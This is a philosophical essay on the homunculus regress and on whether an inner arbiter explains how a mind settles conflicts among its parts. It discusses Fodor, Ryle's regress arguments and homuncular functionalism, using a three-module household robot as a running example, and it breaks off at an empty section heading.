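# The homunculus regress and the idea of an inner arbiter with its own aims

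## What an inner arbiter is supposed to explain

The homunculus regress is an objection in the philosophy of mind to any theory that explains what a person can do, such as see, understand or decide, by placing inside the person another agent who does the same thing. The inner agent's seeing or deciding then needs an explanation too, and if the explanation is the same, there must be another agent inside that one, and so on without end. *Homunculus* is Latin for "little man". Carrie Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* traces the term to the Aristotelian tradition, whose followers explained how an embryo can become an adult by supposing that it contains a tiny preformed man. The term was later used for a little man in the head. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* reproduces a picture of a kind common in children's dictionaries and other popular books of the 1920s and 1930s,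 which shows the brain as a set of offices with a little man working the machinery in each.

An inner arbiter is the part of a mind or system that settles conflicts between the other parts. A person may be hungry, late with some work and due to telephone a friend, all at the same time. One body cannot walk to the kitchen and stay at the desk, yet the person does one thing, usually a fairly sensible one, and says afterwards, "I decided to finish the work". It seems that something inside must have compared the competing aims and chosen between them, and this reasoning is hard to give up. An arbiter need not be a homunculus. A homunculus, in the sense that philosophers object to, is an inner part to which a theory gives the same kind of ability that the part was meant to explain.

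### "Somebody who is in charge"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote, half-jokingly, that if a community of computers lives in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge", and it "had better be me". Marvin Minsky quotes the line in *The Self* (2005), a draft chapter for *The Emotion Machine*, where he argues that people need several models of themselves. Daniel Dennett also quotes it, in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2000), and traces it to Fodor's review of Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* and Henry Plotkin's *Evolution in Mind*. The review appeared in the London Review of Books on 22 January 1998, and Fodor reprinted it in his collection *In Critical Condition*. The magazine lists it as "The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism" on its page *Jerry Fodor*.

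Fodor's remark about being in charge is less of a boast than it looks, because it follows an objection to Pinker and Plotkin. The reading notes in biblio-excerptise's *How the Mind Works* preserve this context. Pinker and Plotkin held that the mind consists mostly of modules, fairly independent computing systems that each solve a narrow class of problems with their own information. Fodor objected that something has to combine the modules' results, and that he could not see how a module could do that. His example was the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon. The visual module keeps producing the wrong size however much astronomy the person knows, but the person is not fooled. Fodor asked who this "I" is that knows better, and how it applies its astronomy to the misleading appearance.

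Fodor was pointing to a hole in a theory, not claiming that a little man fills it. He knew what was wrong with little men. Figdor recounts that in 1968 Fodor wrote a farcical account of shoe-tying, in which a man in the head follows a rulebook. Dennett takes the line as a declaration by someone who thinks that a theory of consciousness must keep a place for the conscious Subject, the one who has the experiences. That is a different demand from Fodor's. Combining what one sees with what one knows about astronomy is a matter of getting the right answer, and a thing might do that, or settle a conflict between its parts, whether or not it has any experiences. Being "in charge" can involve several demands, which are easier to tell apart in a simple case.

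### A robot with three parts

Suppose a household robot's control program has three modules. Battery tracks the robot's charge, Tidiness tracks the dirt on the floors, and Security tracks the doors and windows. At a given moment the robot can recharge at its dock, clean the kitchen, or patrol the house. Each module scores each option, giving higher scores to those that do more for whatever the module tracks.

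| Module | Dock | Clean | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Tidiness | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Battery scores docking highest, Tidiness scores cleaning highest and Security scores patrolling highest, but the robot has one set of wheels and can do only one of these at a time. A tempting solution is to add a fourth part, an arbiter, that reads all nine scores and picks an action.

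People naturally say that Battery "wants" the robot on its dock, although Battery is software that produces numbers. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone who plays against a chess program and thinks "it wants my rook" is taking the intentional stance, and the prediction may well be right, whatever is happening in the circuits. Philosophers disagree about how much such descriptions establish beyond successful prediction. A subagent is a part of a larger agent that can be described this way, as wanting something. A composite agent is an agent made of subagents, whether or not one of them is an arbiter. In these terms, the robot is a composite agent, and Battery, Tidiness and Security are its subagents.

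One can take the intentional stance towards both the whole robot and Battery, so it matters which of them a sentence describes. Philosophers call descriptions of the whole agent personal-level, even when the agent is a dog or a machine, and descriptions of its parts subpersonal-level. "The robot cleaned the kitchen" is a personal-level description, and "Tidiness gave cleaning a 7" is a subpersonal-level one. In Fodor's example, the person who is not fooled by the moon is at the personal level, and the visual module that gets it wrong is at the subpersonal level. An arbiter is a part, so it belongs to the subpersonal level, but people tend to describe it in words they learned to use for whole persons, saying that it understands the situation, weighs the claims, and makes up its mind.

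### Three jobs for one part

The arbiter usually gets three jobs at once, which are competence, settling conflict and unity of aim.

Competence here means choosing intelligently. The robot should dock when its charge is nearly gone, and it should put off cleaning the kitchen floor if a window has just broken. Minsky describes how readily people attribute all such abilities to an inner person. On what he calls the Single-Self view, a person sees because the Self looks out through the eyes, remembers because the Self knows how to recollect whatever is relevant, and has a direction in life because the Self supplies the goals and solves the problems. He objects that these answers keep people from asking how any of the processes work. "The arbiter picks the sensible option" has the same defect, because it doesn't explain what makes the option sensible or how anything could recognize that it is.

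Settling conflict is a simpler job, since it only requires making sure that the robot does one thing at a time. People face the same problem. Minsky imagines a woman, Joan, whose Business Self leans towards the profitable option, while her Ethical Self leans towards the one that fits her ideals and her Social Self towards the one that would please her friends. On his account, what Joan decides depends partly on which of these selves is active at the time. An arbiter can settle a conflict without settling it well. A robot that rolled a die to choose between docking, cleaning and patrolling would never get stuck trying to do all three at once, though choosing this way takes no intelligence.

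Unity of aim means that the system as a whole has one aim and keeps it long enough to make progress. Rolling the die doesn't provide this, since it might send the robot to the dock, call it out on patrol a minute later and then have it clean a third of the kitchen. The modules' scores don't determine a single aim either. Suppose the robot's designer compares the options two at a time and has the robot favour whichever option most of its modules favour. Battery and Security both score docking above cleaning, Battery and Tidiness both score cleaning above patrolling, and Tidiness and Security both score patrolling above docking. Majority voting therefore ranks docking above cleaning, cleaning above patrolling and patrolling above docking, so no option beats both of the others. Other ways of combining the nine scores do produce a winner, but they don't all produce the same one.

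Much of the appeal of an arbiter is that it seems to make goal attribution easy. A goal attribution is a claim that a whole system is pursuing a particular goal, such as "the robot is trying to keep the house safe." On this view, if an arbiter is in charge, the robot's goals are the arbiter's goals.

The jobs can also be separate in other ways. A robot with only one module would have no conflicts to settle but would still need competence to choose a good moment for docking. A robot could also make a good choice every few minutes, given the state of the house at the time, yet show no identifiable aim over a week. Explaining how one job gets done therefore does not explain the others, and arguments about inner arbiters often go wrong because one side has competence in mind and the other has unity of aim.

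Unity of aim also raises the question of where the single aim comes from. It may come from the modules, as when the arbiter is only a selection rule, a fixed procedure that turns the modules' scores into one choice and has no preferences of its own. One such rule adds up the scores for each option and takes the largest total. Or the aim may come from the arbiter. Suppose an arbiter favours a quiet house and sends the robot to its dock because a docked robot makes no noise. None of the three modules tracks noise, so this preference is one of the arbiter's own aims, meaning preferences about outcomes that it does not take from the parts it judges between. An arbiter that counts Security's scores double is harder to classify, because it responds only to what the modules track, but the doubling did not come from them.

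### The objection, and why the regress matters

A theorist might explain how a robot whose modules disagree makes one sensible choice by saying that an arbiter inside the robot looks at the scores and makes a sensible choice. This gives the arbiter the ability that the theorist set out to explain. Unless the theorist can explain the arbiter's choice in some other way, they must give it an arbiter of its own, which raises the same question, and so on.

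Lancaster University compares the result to a set of Russian dolls and quotes Dennett's version, which is about vision. If a little man in the head uses the full powers of human vision to look at a little screen, then his head must contain a smaller man with a smaller screen. The condition about full powers matters a lot, because a little man who could do much less than the person around him would leave less to explain.

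The fact that the series has no end does not by itself refute anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to or generates the next. Some regresses are harmless, such as the natural numbers, where every number has a successor that is also a natural number. Hardly anyone counts this against arithmetic. The principle that every event was caused by an earlier event does get into trouble, because it requires infinitely many past events. There is good evidence that past time is finite, and some reason to think that a finite time cannot contain infinitely many changes. These are independent grounds for thinking that the series of events has to stop, and there are no such grounds for the numbers.

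An endless series of little men inside little men could not fit in a skull, but that is the less serious problem. A regress can also fail as an analysis. The encyclopedia's example is an old puzzle about what it means to say that a thing has a property. One answer is that the thing is bound to the property. But being bound to something is itself a fact of the kind the answer was meant to explain, and so is anything added to explain the binding. If someone finds such statements mysterious, no step in the series helps. Someone who understands them and only wants to know what makes them true may have no reason to object to the regress, because a single state of affairs may make every statement in the series true.

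In the homunculus objection, a vicious regress is an endless series in which each step leaves unexplained what the series was meant to explain. Whether the arbiter starts one therefore depends on what someone wanted to know. If a technician asks which component of the robot sends the command to the wheels, "the arbiter" is a good answer, even if nobody ever finds out how the arbiter works. It does not answer someone who asks how a thing made of such components can choose sensibly at all. Other regresses are harmless whichever question is asked. If the robot docks, for example, then it is true that it docks, and it is true that this is true, and so on forever, but nobody needs the later steps to understand the docking.

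The explanation therefore fails at the first arbiter, and the infinite series is more a symptom of that failure. A theorist who stops at the first arbiter and declines to discuss its workings avoids the series but still explains nothing about competence. William Bechtel, whom Figdor quotes, says that a homunculus with the same capacities as its host "clearly produces no explanatory gain". The series may have other faults too. In *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, Nolan (2001) argues that regresses can be vicious for several reasons, and that some are vicious only because they multiply entities beyond what a theory can justify, which is a matter of weighing drawbacks against benefits. An endless series of homunculi would do badly on that test too.

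Gilbert Ryle used an argument similar to this objection against the idea that every intelligent act must have an inner act of thinking behind it. Other philosophers keep inner agents but try to avoid the objection by "discharging" them, which means replacing each one with simpler parts, and those with simpler parts again, until no part needs the ability that the theory is explaining. The view that a mind can be explained by dividing it repeatedly into simpler parts, each defined by its job, is called homuncular functionalism. Figdor rejects this view but calls it arguably the received framework for explaining the mind as part of nature.

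## Ryle's case that an inner decider explains nothing

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked a picture of the person that he called, with deliberate abusiveness, the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine. On this picture, which he traced mainly to Descartes, the body is a machine in space and the mind is a second, hidden thing that drives it. When someone does something clever or deliberate, the cleverness belongs to a hidden mental event, and the visible action is clever only because of that event. Ryle objected that such a mind is just another engine inside the first, and that nobody knows anything about how it governs the body.

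Ryle's two regress arguments apply to an inner decider whatever it is made of. The rule regress concerns acting intelligently, and the volition regress concerns acting voluntarily. Some of his other objections are to an immaterial mind, the "ghost in the machine", so they don't apply to an arbiter built from circuits or nerve cells.

### The rule regress

Ryle's name for his opponents' view was the "intellectualist legend". According to the legend, acting intelligently means doing two things, first considering a rule about what to do and then carrying it out. A chef has to go over the recipe in his head before he can cook from it, and a chess player has to run through the rules and some tactical advice before making a good move. Ryle's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

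1. An act is intelligent only if an earlier inner act, that of considering a suitable rule, guided it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that a person does either intelligently or stupidly.
3. Considering a rule stupidly does not make the act that follows intelligent.
4. So behind every intelligent act there is an earlier intelligent act, and behind that one another, without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series of earlier acts before doing anything.
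6. People do sometimes act intelligently.
7. So premise 1 is false.

Considering a rule takes good sense both in picking the rule and in fitting it to the case. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning could call to mind any of thousands of maxims, and thinking of a cooking recipe would be silly and no help to the rescue. Rules are also too general to settle how they apply to a particular situation, so a soldier can agree with every principle in Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and still be a poor general. The household robot would have the same trouble. If its arbiter has the rule "security before cleaning", the arbiter must still recognise that a smashed window is a matter of security and that a window someone opened on a hot afternoon probably isn't. More rules about windows would help only if the arbiter could tell when to use them.

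The argument depends on premise 1 covering every intelligent act, inner ones included. If a defender of the legend claims only that *some* intelligent acts owe their intelligence to an earlier act of considering a rule, then that earlier act may be intelligent with nothing behind it, and the regress stops. Ryle did not object to this weaker claim. He agreed that people often plan, and that a chess player may need time to do it. He also thought that many intelligent acts have no planning behind them. A witty person can't state the rules by which he makes his jokes, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. But if some acts are intelligent without any earlier consideration of a rule, then considering a rule isn't what makes an act intelligent, and the defender still has to explain what does.

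Ian Gallie raised a halfway position in 1948, in one of the earliest replies to Ryle, which Kremer (2017) recounts in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*. Gallie allowed that Ryle's argument works if premise 1 is a definition of intelligence, but thought the definition so plainly circular that it was hardly worth refuting. If premise 1 is instead a claim about how people in fact operate, it might hold for practical acts, such as cooking or swimming, but not for acts of thinking. Clever cooking would then require clever thinking, but the thinking would get its cleverness from another source, so no regress would follow. The position doesn't explain what that other source is, or why it couldn't make the cooking clever directly.

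### The volition regress

The chapter on the will in *The Concept of Mind* concerns the theory that behind every voluntary movement there is a volition, a special mental act of willing that turns a wish into a movement of the muscles. Ryle denied that people have any such "Faculty, immaterial Organ, or Ministry". Some of his objections concern evidence. Nobody reports having performed five quick volitions before lunch, and a believer in volitions has trouble saying how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. Objections of this kind count against volitions as conscious events. They count for much less against an unconscious mechanism, which people would not expect to notice. The regress is more general:

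1. An act is voluntary only if a volition caused it.
2. This applies to mental acts as well as to movements, since a person can think resolutely or imagine wickedly.
3. A volition is a mental act, so it is either voluntary or involuntary.
4. If the volition is involuntary, the act that it causes is not voluntary either.
5. If the volition is voluntary, an earlier volition caused it, and the same question arises about that one, without end.
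6. So volitions cannot be what makes acts voluntary.

This argument also depends on the universal claim in premise 1. If only some voluntary acts come from volitions, a volition can be voluntary without coming from another volition, but then something other than a volition can make an act voluntary. Some defenders of volitions have also tried to avoid premise 3 by suggesting that "voluntary" and "involuntary" don't apply to volitions at all. Ryle answered that in that case "virtuous" and "wicked" probably don't either, which would be a problem for moralists who base everything on the will.

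Premise 4 seems to me the sort of premise on which a reader may reasonably hesitate.

A woman does not choose to be thirsty, yet she drinks voluntarily, so an act with an involuntary cause can still be voluntary. Ryle could answer that thirst is a want, not an act of willing, and that someone who couldn't help willing is more like someone who was pushed. A defender of acts of will might then say that an act is voluntary when it comes from the agent's own wants, whether or not she chose to have them. That stops the regress, but it makes a separate act of will unnecessary, because the wants already explain why the act is voluntary.

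Ryle took more seriously a process that people do go through, hesitating between options and then picking one, which is what an inner arbiter is meant to do. He gave several reasons for not treating this process as the source of voluntary action. Most voluntary acts don't follow any indecision. People also choose to do things and then, from weakness of will, fail to do them. And if choosing is itself voluntary, it would need an earlier choice to choose, and so on.

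Ryle replaced the inner event with facts about what people can do. To decide whether a boy is at fault for tying a granny-knot instead of a reef-knot, his teacher finds out whether he had learned reef-knots and usually got them right, and whether anyone forced his hand or his fingers were numb. The teacher needs no report on the boy's volitions. Ryle treated intelligence in the same way. A soldier's single bull's-eye may be luck or marksmanship, and spectators can tell which by watching what he does when the wind changes or the target moves. Ryle held that a skill is a disposition, meaning a standing readiness to act in certain ways in certain conditions, and that acting skilfully is doing one thing in a particular manner.

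### Whom was Ryle attacking?

Ryle named almost none of his opponents, and critics have accused him of inventing them. The philosopher Susanne Langer did so in a hostile review in 1951. Jason Stanley, who holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts, repeated the charge in *Know How* (2011). Stanley considers it "manifestly absurd" to suppose that people recite propositions to themselves before every intelligent act, so he thinks Ryle was attacking a straw man.

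Kremer replies that respectable philosophers did hold something very close to the intellectualist legend. He names G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, and quotes H. H. Price, who wrote in 1933 that people control their actions by thinking of a plan or principle. "Intellectualism" was also a familiar word in a long dispute in philosophy, psychology and political science about how far reasoning governs human conduct. On Kremer's reading, Ryle stood between the two camps, because both assumed that reason could enter into action only in the way the legend describes. Kremer admits that he has no passage in which Ryle addresses the anti-intellectualists of his day. He relies partly on the books Ryle owned, and Ryle left no marks on the page of Stout that Kremer uses as an example. The evidence shows that philosophers held the position at the time, but it is weaker on whether Ryle had these particular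 writers in mind.

A second defence concerns what the legend is. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, point out that Stanley misquoted a key passage. Where Ryle wrote "This point", Stanley inserted "[The intellectualist point]", which turned a remark Ryle endorsed into one he was attacking. Ryle's actual point was that a well-regulated clock keeps good time without being intelligent, while an intelligent person regulates what she does and corrects her own mistakes. As Bäckström and Gustafsson read him, Ryle rejects every account on which intelligence is an extra feature added to behaviour that lacks it, whether that feature comes before the act or along with it, and whether or not the person is conscious of it.

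This reading makes Ryle's target harder to dismiss, but the regress argument alone can't refute it. The regress starts only if the extra feature is itself something a person can do well or badly. Considering a rule meets that condition, but having quick reflexes doesn't. Ryle needs a different argument against features like quick reflexes.

The historical quarrel matters less for inner arbiters, because an arbiter that hears the other parts, weighs what they want and then issues an order performs a separate operation before the action, and so falls within even the narrowest version of Ryle's target. Dennett suggests in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that Ryle left his opponents anonymous on purpose, because he was after errors that everybody laughs at once someone points them out but that few people avoid. Hardly any theorist would write that a little man makes the decisions, but it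 is much easier to write that the arbiter "considers the options" without noticing that this is the same idea.

### Looking for the University

Ryle's other argument concerns what he called category mistakes, in which someone treats a thing of one logical type as if it belonged to another. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these work together, but he supposes it is another building or institution of the same sort. A child watches the battalions and batteries of a division march past and asks when the division will appear. A foreigner at his first cricket match learns who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do the jobs they already have.

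The same mistake is possible about the unity of a mind. Someone who has inspected the robot's Battery, Tidiness and Security modules, the circuit that adds up their scores and the motor that turns the wheels might still ask which component makes all this one robot. It may be that no component does. There is one robot because the scores are added into one sum, which drives one set of wheels. Unity of aim could be more like team spirit. If each module gave extra points to whatever job the robot had already begun, the robot would tend to finish the kitchen floor before going on patrol. Its steadiness would then come from how the modules score jobs, with no need for a further part.

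Ryle's examples don't show that there is no arbiter. A division usually has a commanding officer, who is one more soldier and could march past with the rest. He isn't the division, but without him the battalions might set off in different directions. So unity can be a matter of organisation, as Ryle says, and the organisation can still include somebody in charge. Organisation by itself also doesn't explain unity of aim. A university can remain one university while its colleges disagree for years about nearly everything, but a robot whose modules pulled its wheels in different directions would hardly count as having one aim.

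The argument is stronger against the idea that the arbiter is *me*. Julia Tanney's *Gilbert Ryle*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his view that "I" works like "here" or "now". It indicates whoever is speaking and doesn't name a further being inside the speaker. Thinking of the Self as a business with an executive branch and subordinate departments only adds more puzzles. When Fodor joked that the somebody in charge of his head had better be him, "him" meant Jerry Fodor, the whole man. Fodor can be in charge in that sense whether or not any part of him is in charge of the others.

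### The three jobs again

The regress is most damaging when the arbiter is meant to explain competence. If acting sensibly requires an inner arbiter that chooses sensibly, then the arbiter's choice needs another arbiter to explain it, just as considering a rule sensibly would require first considering another rule. Making the arbiter faster, unconscious or electronic doesn't stop the regress.

Settling a conflict is different, since even a die can do it. The circuit that adds up the robot's scores doesn't choose to add them, so there is no earlier choice to look for. A regress does threaten if the arbiter must mediate between parts that have nothing in common. *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an address Ryle gave before the book, considers the idea that theory cannot move the body and impulses cannot follow rules, so a go-between must apply theory to impulse. The go-between would have to resemble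 both. But if theory and impulse really couldn't combine, the go-between would have to split along the same line, and its two halves would need a go-between of their own. Ryle called this go-between a "schizophrenic broker". The robot avoids the regress because its modules all produce numbers on one scale, which the adding circuit can use directly. The regress is a bigger problem for a theory that makes the parts of the mind so unlike each other that only an interpreter could connect them.

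If an inner arbiter is supposed to explain why a robot has a single aim, something must explain why the arbiter's own aim is single. If the arbiter has competing parts and needs an inner arbiter to unify them, the regress begins again. If it simply has one fixed preference, such as for a quiet house, there is no regress, since nobody need suppose that the arbiter chose its preference. But it remains to be shown why the preference of one part should count as the aim of the whole robot. Locating the robot's unity in the arbiter comes close to mistaking one college for the whole University.

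### Fodor's answer and Tanney's reply

Ryle's arguments seem to threaten cognitive science, which explains intelligent behaviour by inner processes that use information. In the introduction to *The Language of Thought* (1975), a defence of the view that thinking is computation over inner symbols, Fodor said it was hard to find an area of cognitive psychology to which Ryle's arguments would not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* quotes Fodor's admission that if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to conceptual questions, "I am in trouble".

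Part of the answer to Ryle is to deny that the series has to continue. Kremer describes Fodor, and Stanley after him, as putting automatic mechanisms behind intelligent thinking. These mechanisms aren't intelligent, so they don't need an earlier intelligent act to guide them. This is Gallie's halfway position with a definite account of what ends the series. A pocket calculator follows the rules of addition without first consulting a rule about how to consult rules, because its circuits just work that way.

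Ryle held that asking what makes a clown's tumbling clever is asking what "clever" means when people apply it to him, namely that he tumbles on purpose, after practice, at the right moment and without hurting himself. A cognitive scientist can accept this and still ask a different question, which is what goes on in the clown that enables him to do it. Similarly, a pill is a sleeping pill because it puts people to sleep, and a chemist can still explain which compound does so and how.

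Tanney thinks that Fodor's responses fail. She first argues that people could call each other clever, and correct each other when they were wrong, long before anyone had a theory of inner computations. Most people still know nothing of such computations, so they can't be reporting them when they call someone clever. She also argues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, that a defender of the legend begs the question by appealing to mental representations, because Ryle disputed that intelligence requires them. In *Volume Introduction*, she adds that participants in today's debates take these posits for granted, which makes his arguments hard to see. Some philosophers propose that a person's knowledge of a fact can lead straight to an intelligent act, without the person first considering the fact. Tanney asks what this explains and what would count as evidence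 for it.

Her point about the meaning of "clever" is a good objection to the claim that being clever *is* having a certain inner process. It is a weaker objection to someone who only wants to know how a clever thing manages to be clever. We also don't always have to infer the inner process from the behaviour it is meant to explain. An engineer can open the robot, find the adding circuit, change it, and watch the robot choose differently. A theorist may also propose representations as a hypothesis and test it without begging the question, as they would if they assumed representations in an argument with Ryle.

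Fodor's answer is incomplete. The cases that troubled Ryle were choosing the right rule and applying it to the situation, which are harder than addition. Saying that an automatic mechanism does these things explains no more than saying that an arbiter does, until someone shows how a mechanism with no good sense of its own could do them, for instance by dividing the job among parts that each do something simpler.

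## Ending the regress by taking the arbiter apart

A theorist can keep an inner arbiter and still avoid the regress by giving it less to do. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued this in his 1961 chapter "In Defense of Homunculi", and Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017) quotes the central passage to attack it. Attneave held that theorists fall into a regress only if they "try to make the homunculus do everything". Each process they specify outside the homunculus is one it no longer has to perform. He thought there could even be a homunculus inside a homunculus, so long as the outer one did something that the inner one didn't.

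Such a series has to stop. Suppose the household robot's arbiter reads the scores, adds them, stores the totals, compares the totals and starts the right motor. A theorist explains the reading and leaves the other four jobs to an inner arbiter, then explains the adding and leaves three jobs to an arbiter inside that one. The innermost arbiter has one job and contains no other arbiter. In general, an arbiter with *n* jobs can contain at most *n* − 1 smaller ones. For a human being *n* might be enormous, but the series would still be finite.

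Fodor defended little men on similar grounds in 1968. He imagined a little man in the head who ties shoes by following a rulebook. The obvious objection is that nobody has explained how the little man does it. Fodor replied that the explanation lay in the instructions (quoted in Pasanek 2011). The little man was a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply the instructions to the laces. Fodor knew of no correct theory of those faculties, but he thought that giving their work to a little man at least made the gap easy to see. Michael Dawson's *Architectures against Homunculi* (LibreTexts) quotes his proposal for making progress, which was to replace each little man with less ambitious ones who have fewer unexplained things to do. Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of this kind of explanation.

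In *Brainstorms*, a 1978 collection of essays, Dennett took his model from artificial intelligence. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the task among parts that recognise questions, tell subjects from predicates and ignore irrelevant readings. These parts look like a committee of clever clerks. The programmer divides each clerk into less clever ones until the remaining clerks only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and it no longer helps to think of them as clerks. Dennett called the early, clever clerks "intelligence loans", and held that a program that runs has repaid them all, because a computer can't carry out a step the programmer has left vague. He had once scorned theories that replaced the little man in the brain with a committee, but he now called his scorn a big mistake.

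The philosopher William Lycan named the view homuncular functionalism, according to Gessell and De Brigard's *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (2018). In a passage that Figdor quotes, Lycan replaces the single homunculus with a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person they make up.

Dividing an inner arbiter in two is not enough to end the regress. Programmers often split a problem-solver into a generator, which proposes solutions, and a tester, which accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. Dennett compared this to the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose. But the tester is a sort of arbiter, and it could need as much judgement as the inventor it was supposed to explain. Dennett accepted this, writing that the generators and testers people notice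 in their own thinking are "highly intelligent homunculi", so a theorist must divide them too.

### The conditions for discharging a homunculus

A theory has discharged its homunculi when it meets four conditions:

1. Each part needs strictly less of the ability than the whole that it helps to explain.
2. The division ends after a finite number of steps.
3. A machine could do the work of every part at the bottom.
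4. The theory specifies how the parts connect, including what each part receives from the others and in what order they work.

Figdor divides the demand for less ability in two, requiring that a part's capacity be different from the whole's and that it be simpler. Without simpler parts, a longer list of steps explains nothing. Dawson imagines somebody trying to work out how a calculator does its sums. The investigator finds that it works in three steps, and then that the first step consists of four smaller ones. If each of the four is as puzzling as the original step, the investigator has more to explain than before. Explaining division as repeated subtraction is an advance, because a device can subtract and count its subtractions without being able to divide.

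Making each part simpler than the last doesn't guarantee that the regress ends. If every arbiter contained another with half its ability, the series would go on forever. Attneave's series ends because each step removes a whole job from a finite list. A series can also end too soon. A theory whose smallest part "judges which need is most urgent" leaves the judging unexplained. This is why Dennett required that the smallest parts do nothing that calls for intelligence.

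Dennett drew a further consequence from this requirement. A step that calls for no intelligence is one that any fool could carry out by following instructions. Church's Thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, holds roughly that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure of that kind. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table. So if the thesis is true, a machine can do anything that belongs at the bottom of a legitimate explanation. An opponent of mechanism can't escape this by proposing bottom parts that do what no machine could do, because those parts would still be homunculi. Dennett admitted that nobody can prove Church's Thesis, though he thought it very reasonable. He also assumed that a complete psychology is possible, which a believer in an inexplicable self would deny.

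In a brain, it is less clear where the division into simpler parts ends. On the original view, as Gessell and De Brigard describe it, neurons were the parts that a theorist could describe without mental vocabulary. By 2017 Dennett regretted the tidy bureaucracy that his word "committee" suggested, and he placed the machine-like parts among the proteins inside neurons. Gessell and De Brigard argue that this is a problem for the method, because a theorist who divides a person's abilities from the top may arrive at a hierarchy that doesn't match the one a biologist builds up from neurons. The regress doesn't return, since a division that continues into the proteins still ends, but it becomes harder to tell whether a proposed division is the one that the brain has.

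### The robot's arbiter in pieces

To pick an action from the nine scores, the robot's arbiter needs only an adder, a comparator (a circuit that receives two numbers and passes on the larger) and wires that carry each total along with a label for its option. With the scores that Battery, Tidiness and Security gave earlier, the work goes as follows:

1. The adder receives the scores for docking, 8, 1 and 2, and produces 11.
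2. It receives the scores for cleaning, 5, 7 and 1, and produces 13.
3. It receives the scores for patrolling, 1, 2 and 6, and produces 9.
4. The comparator receives 11 for docking and 13 for cleaning, and passes on the 13.
5. It receives 13 for cleaning and 9 for patrolling, and passes on the 13 again.
6. The label on that total, "clean", closes the switch that starts the cleaning routine.

The comparator itself divides into simpler parts. In binary notation, 11 is 1011 and 13 is 1101. A circuit can compare two such numbers digit by digit from the left until it reaches a place where they differ, and the number with a 1 there is larger. Here the first digits match and the second digits are 0 and 1, so 13 goes through. The adder also works on single digits. One group of switches produces a 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1, and another group produces a 1 to carry if both are. Each switch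 is either open or closed and makes no choice that needs explaining.

No component in this chain wanted a clean kitchen. The adder would have added any three numbers in the same way. No component surveyed the household's needs and decided what mattered most, but the arbiter as a whole settled the conflict reasonably, given these scores.

Much of this depended on the wiring. Suppose an engineer disconnects the adder and has the comparator pick the option with the highest single score. Docking's highest score is 8, cleaning's is 7 and patrolling's is 6, so the robot goes to its dock. The comparator is no smarter or dumber than before. Someone who had only a list of the robot's components couldn't tell whether it compromises among its modules or follows whichever one gives the highest score. Dennett, quoted in LibreTexts, describes discharging homunculi as "organizing armies of such idiots to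 do the work", and the organization is as much a part of the explanation as the simple parts are.

Dennett thought that explaining how the robot chooses doesn't show that its choice is an illusion. People used to argue in the same way that a computer can't really think, because all it can do is add, subtract, multiply and divide. By that reasoning it can't really multiply either, because it only adds very fast, and it can't really add, because it only opens and closes switches. He thought this proves far too much, since it implies that computers never do anything interesting, although they guide rockets to the moon.

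He agreed that some explanations do expose an illusion. A female *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. She seems to be taking care. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, and one wasp did so forty times. On Dennett's account, her care is exposed as an illusion because her routine is so simple and rigid. Having a mechanism is not enough to expose one, since on his view people have a mechanism too. The robot's arbiter does poorly by this standard, because its routine is simpler than the wasp's. If the robot behaves sensibly as the household changes around it, that must be mostly because of the scores.

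### Where the scores and the weights come from

Suppose somebody breaks a window and Security raises its score for patrolling from 6 to 11. Patrolling now totals 14, and the robot leaves the kitchen to look. The arbiter adds and compares as it did before. Security did the difficult part by recognising the broken window as urgent, so Ryle's problem of fitting a rule to a case recurs inside one of the modules.

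Nizami quotes Dennett's general principle that the more earlier parts have interpreted some information, the less clever the part that uses it needs to be. An arbiter that received raw pictures from the robot's cameras would have to recognise broken glass, estimate dirt and read a battery gauge. The actual arbiter can simply add, but only because the modules have already done this work and passed on the results as numbers. Taking the arbiter apart has therefore moved the unexplained competence into the modules. The theorist must still divide Security into simpler parts, and recognising broken glass is much harder to divide than adding.

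How the adder works doesn't explain why a point from Battery counts as much as a point from Tidiness. If the engineer counted Battery's scores twice, docking would beat cleaning by 19 to 18. Something else set the equal weights, perhaps the designer or a learning process like that of the chess programs Dennett mentions, which adjust their own weightings based on their results. We also need to explain why the modules share a scale, so that an 8 from one means as much as an 8 from another.

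Dennett gave a general account of where such selectivity comes from. In his account, a part that is good at picking the right things either inherited the ability or learned it. If it inherited the ability, natural selection tried out many variants and kept the ones that worked. If it learned, a similar process took place in the creature's own history. Either way, the explanation ends in a process of trial and selection that needs no intelligence, so a clever part doesn't need a clever designer. But this account is only an outline, and it doesn't explain why Tidiness gave cleaning a 7.

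### Do Attneave and Dennett assume the regress away?

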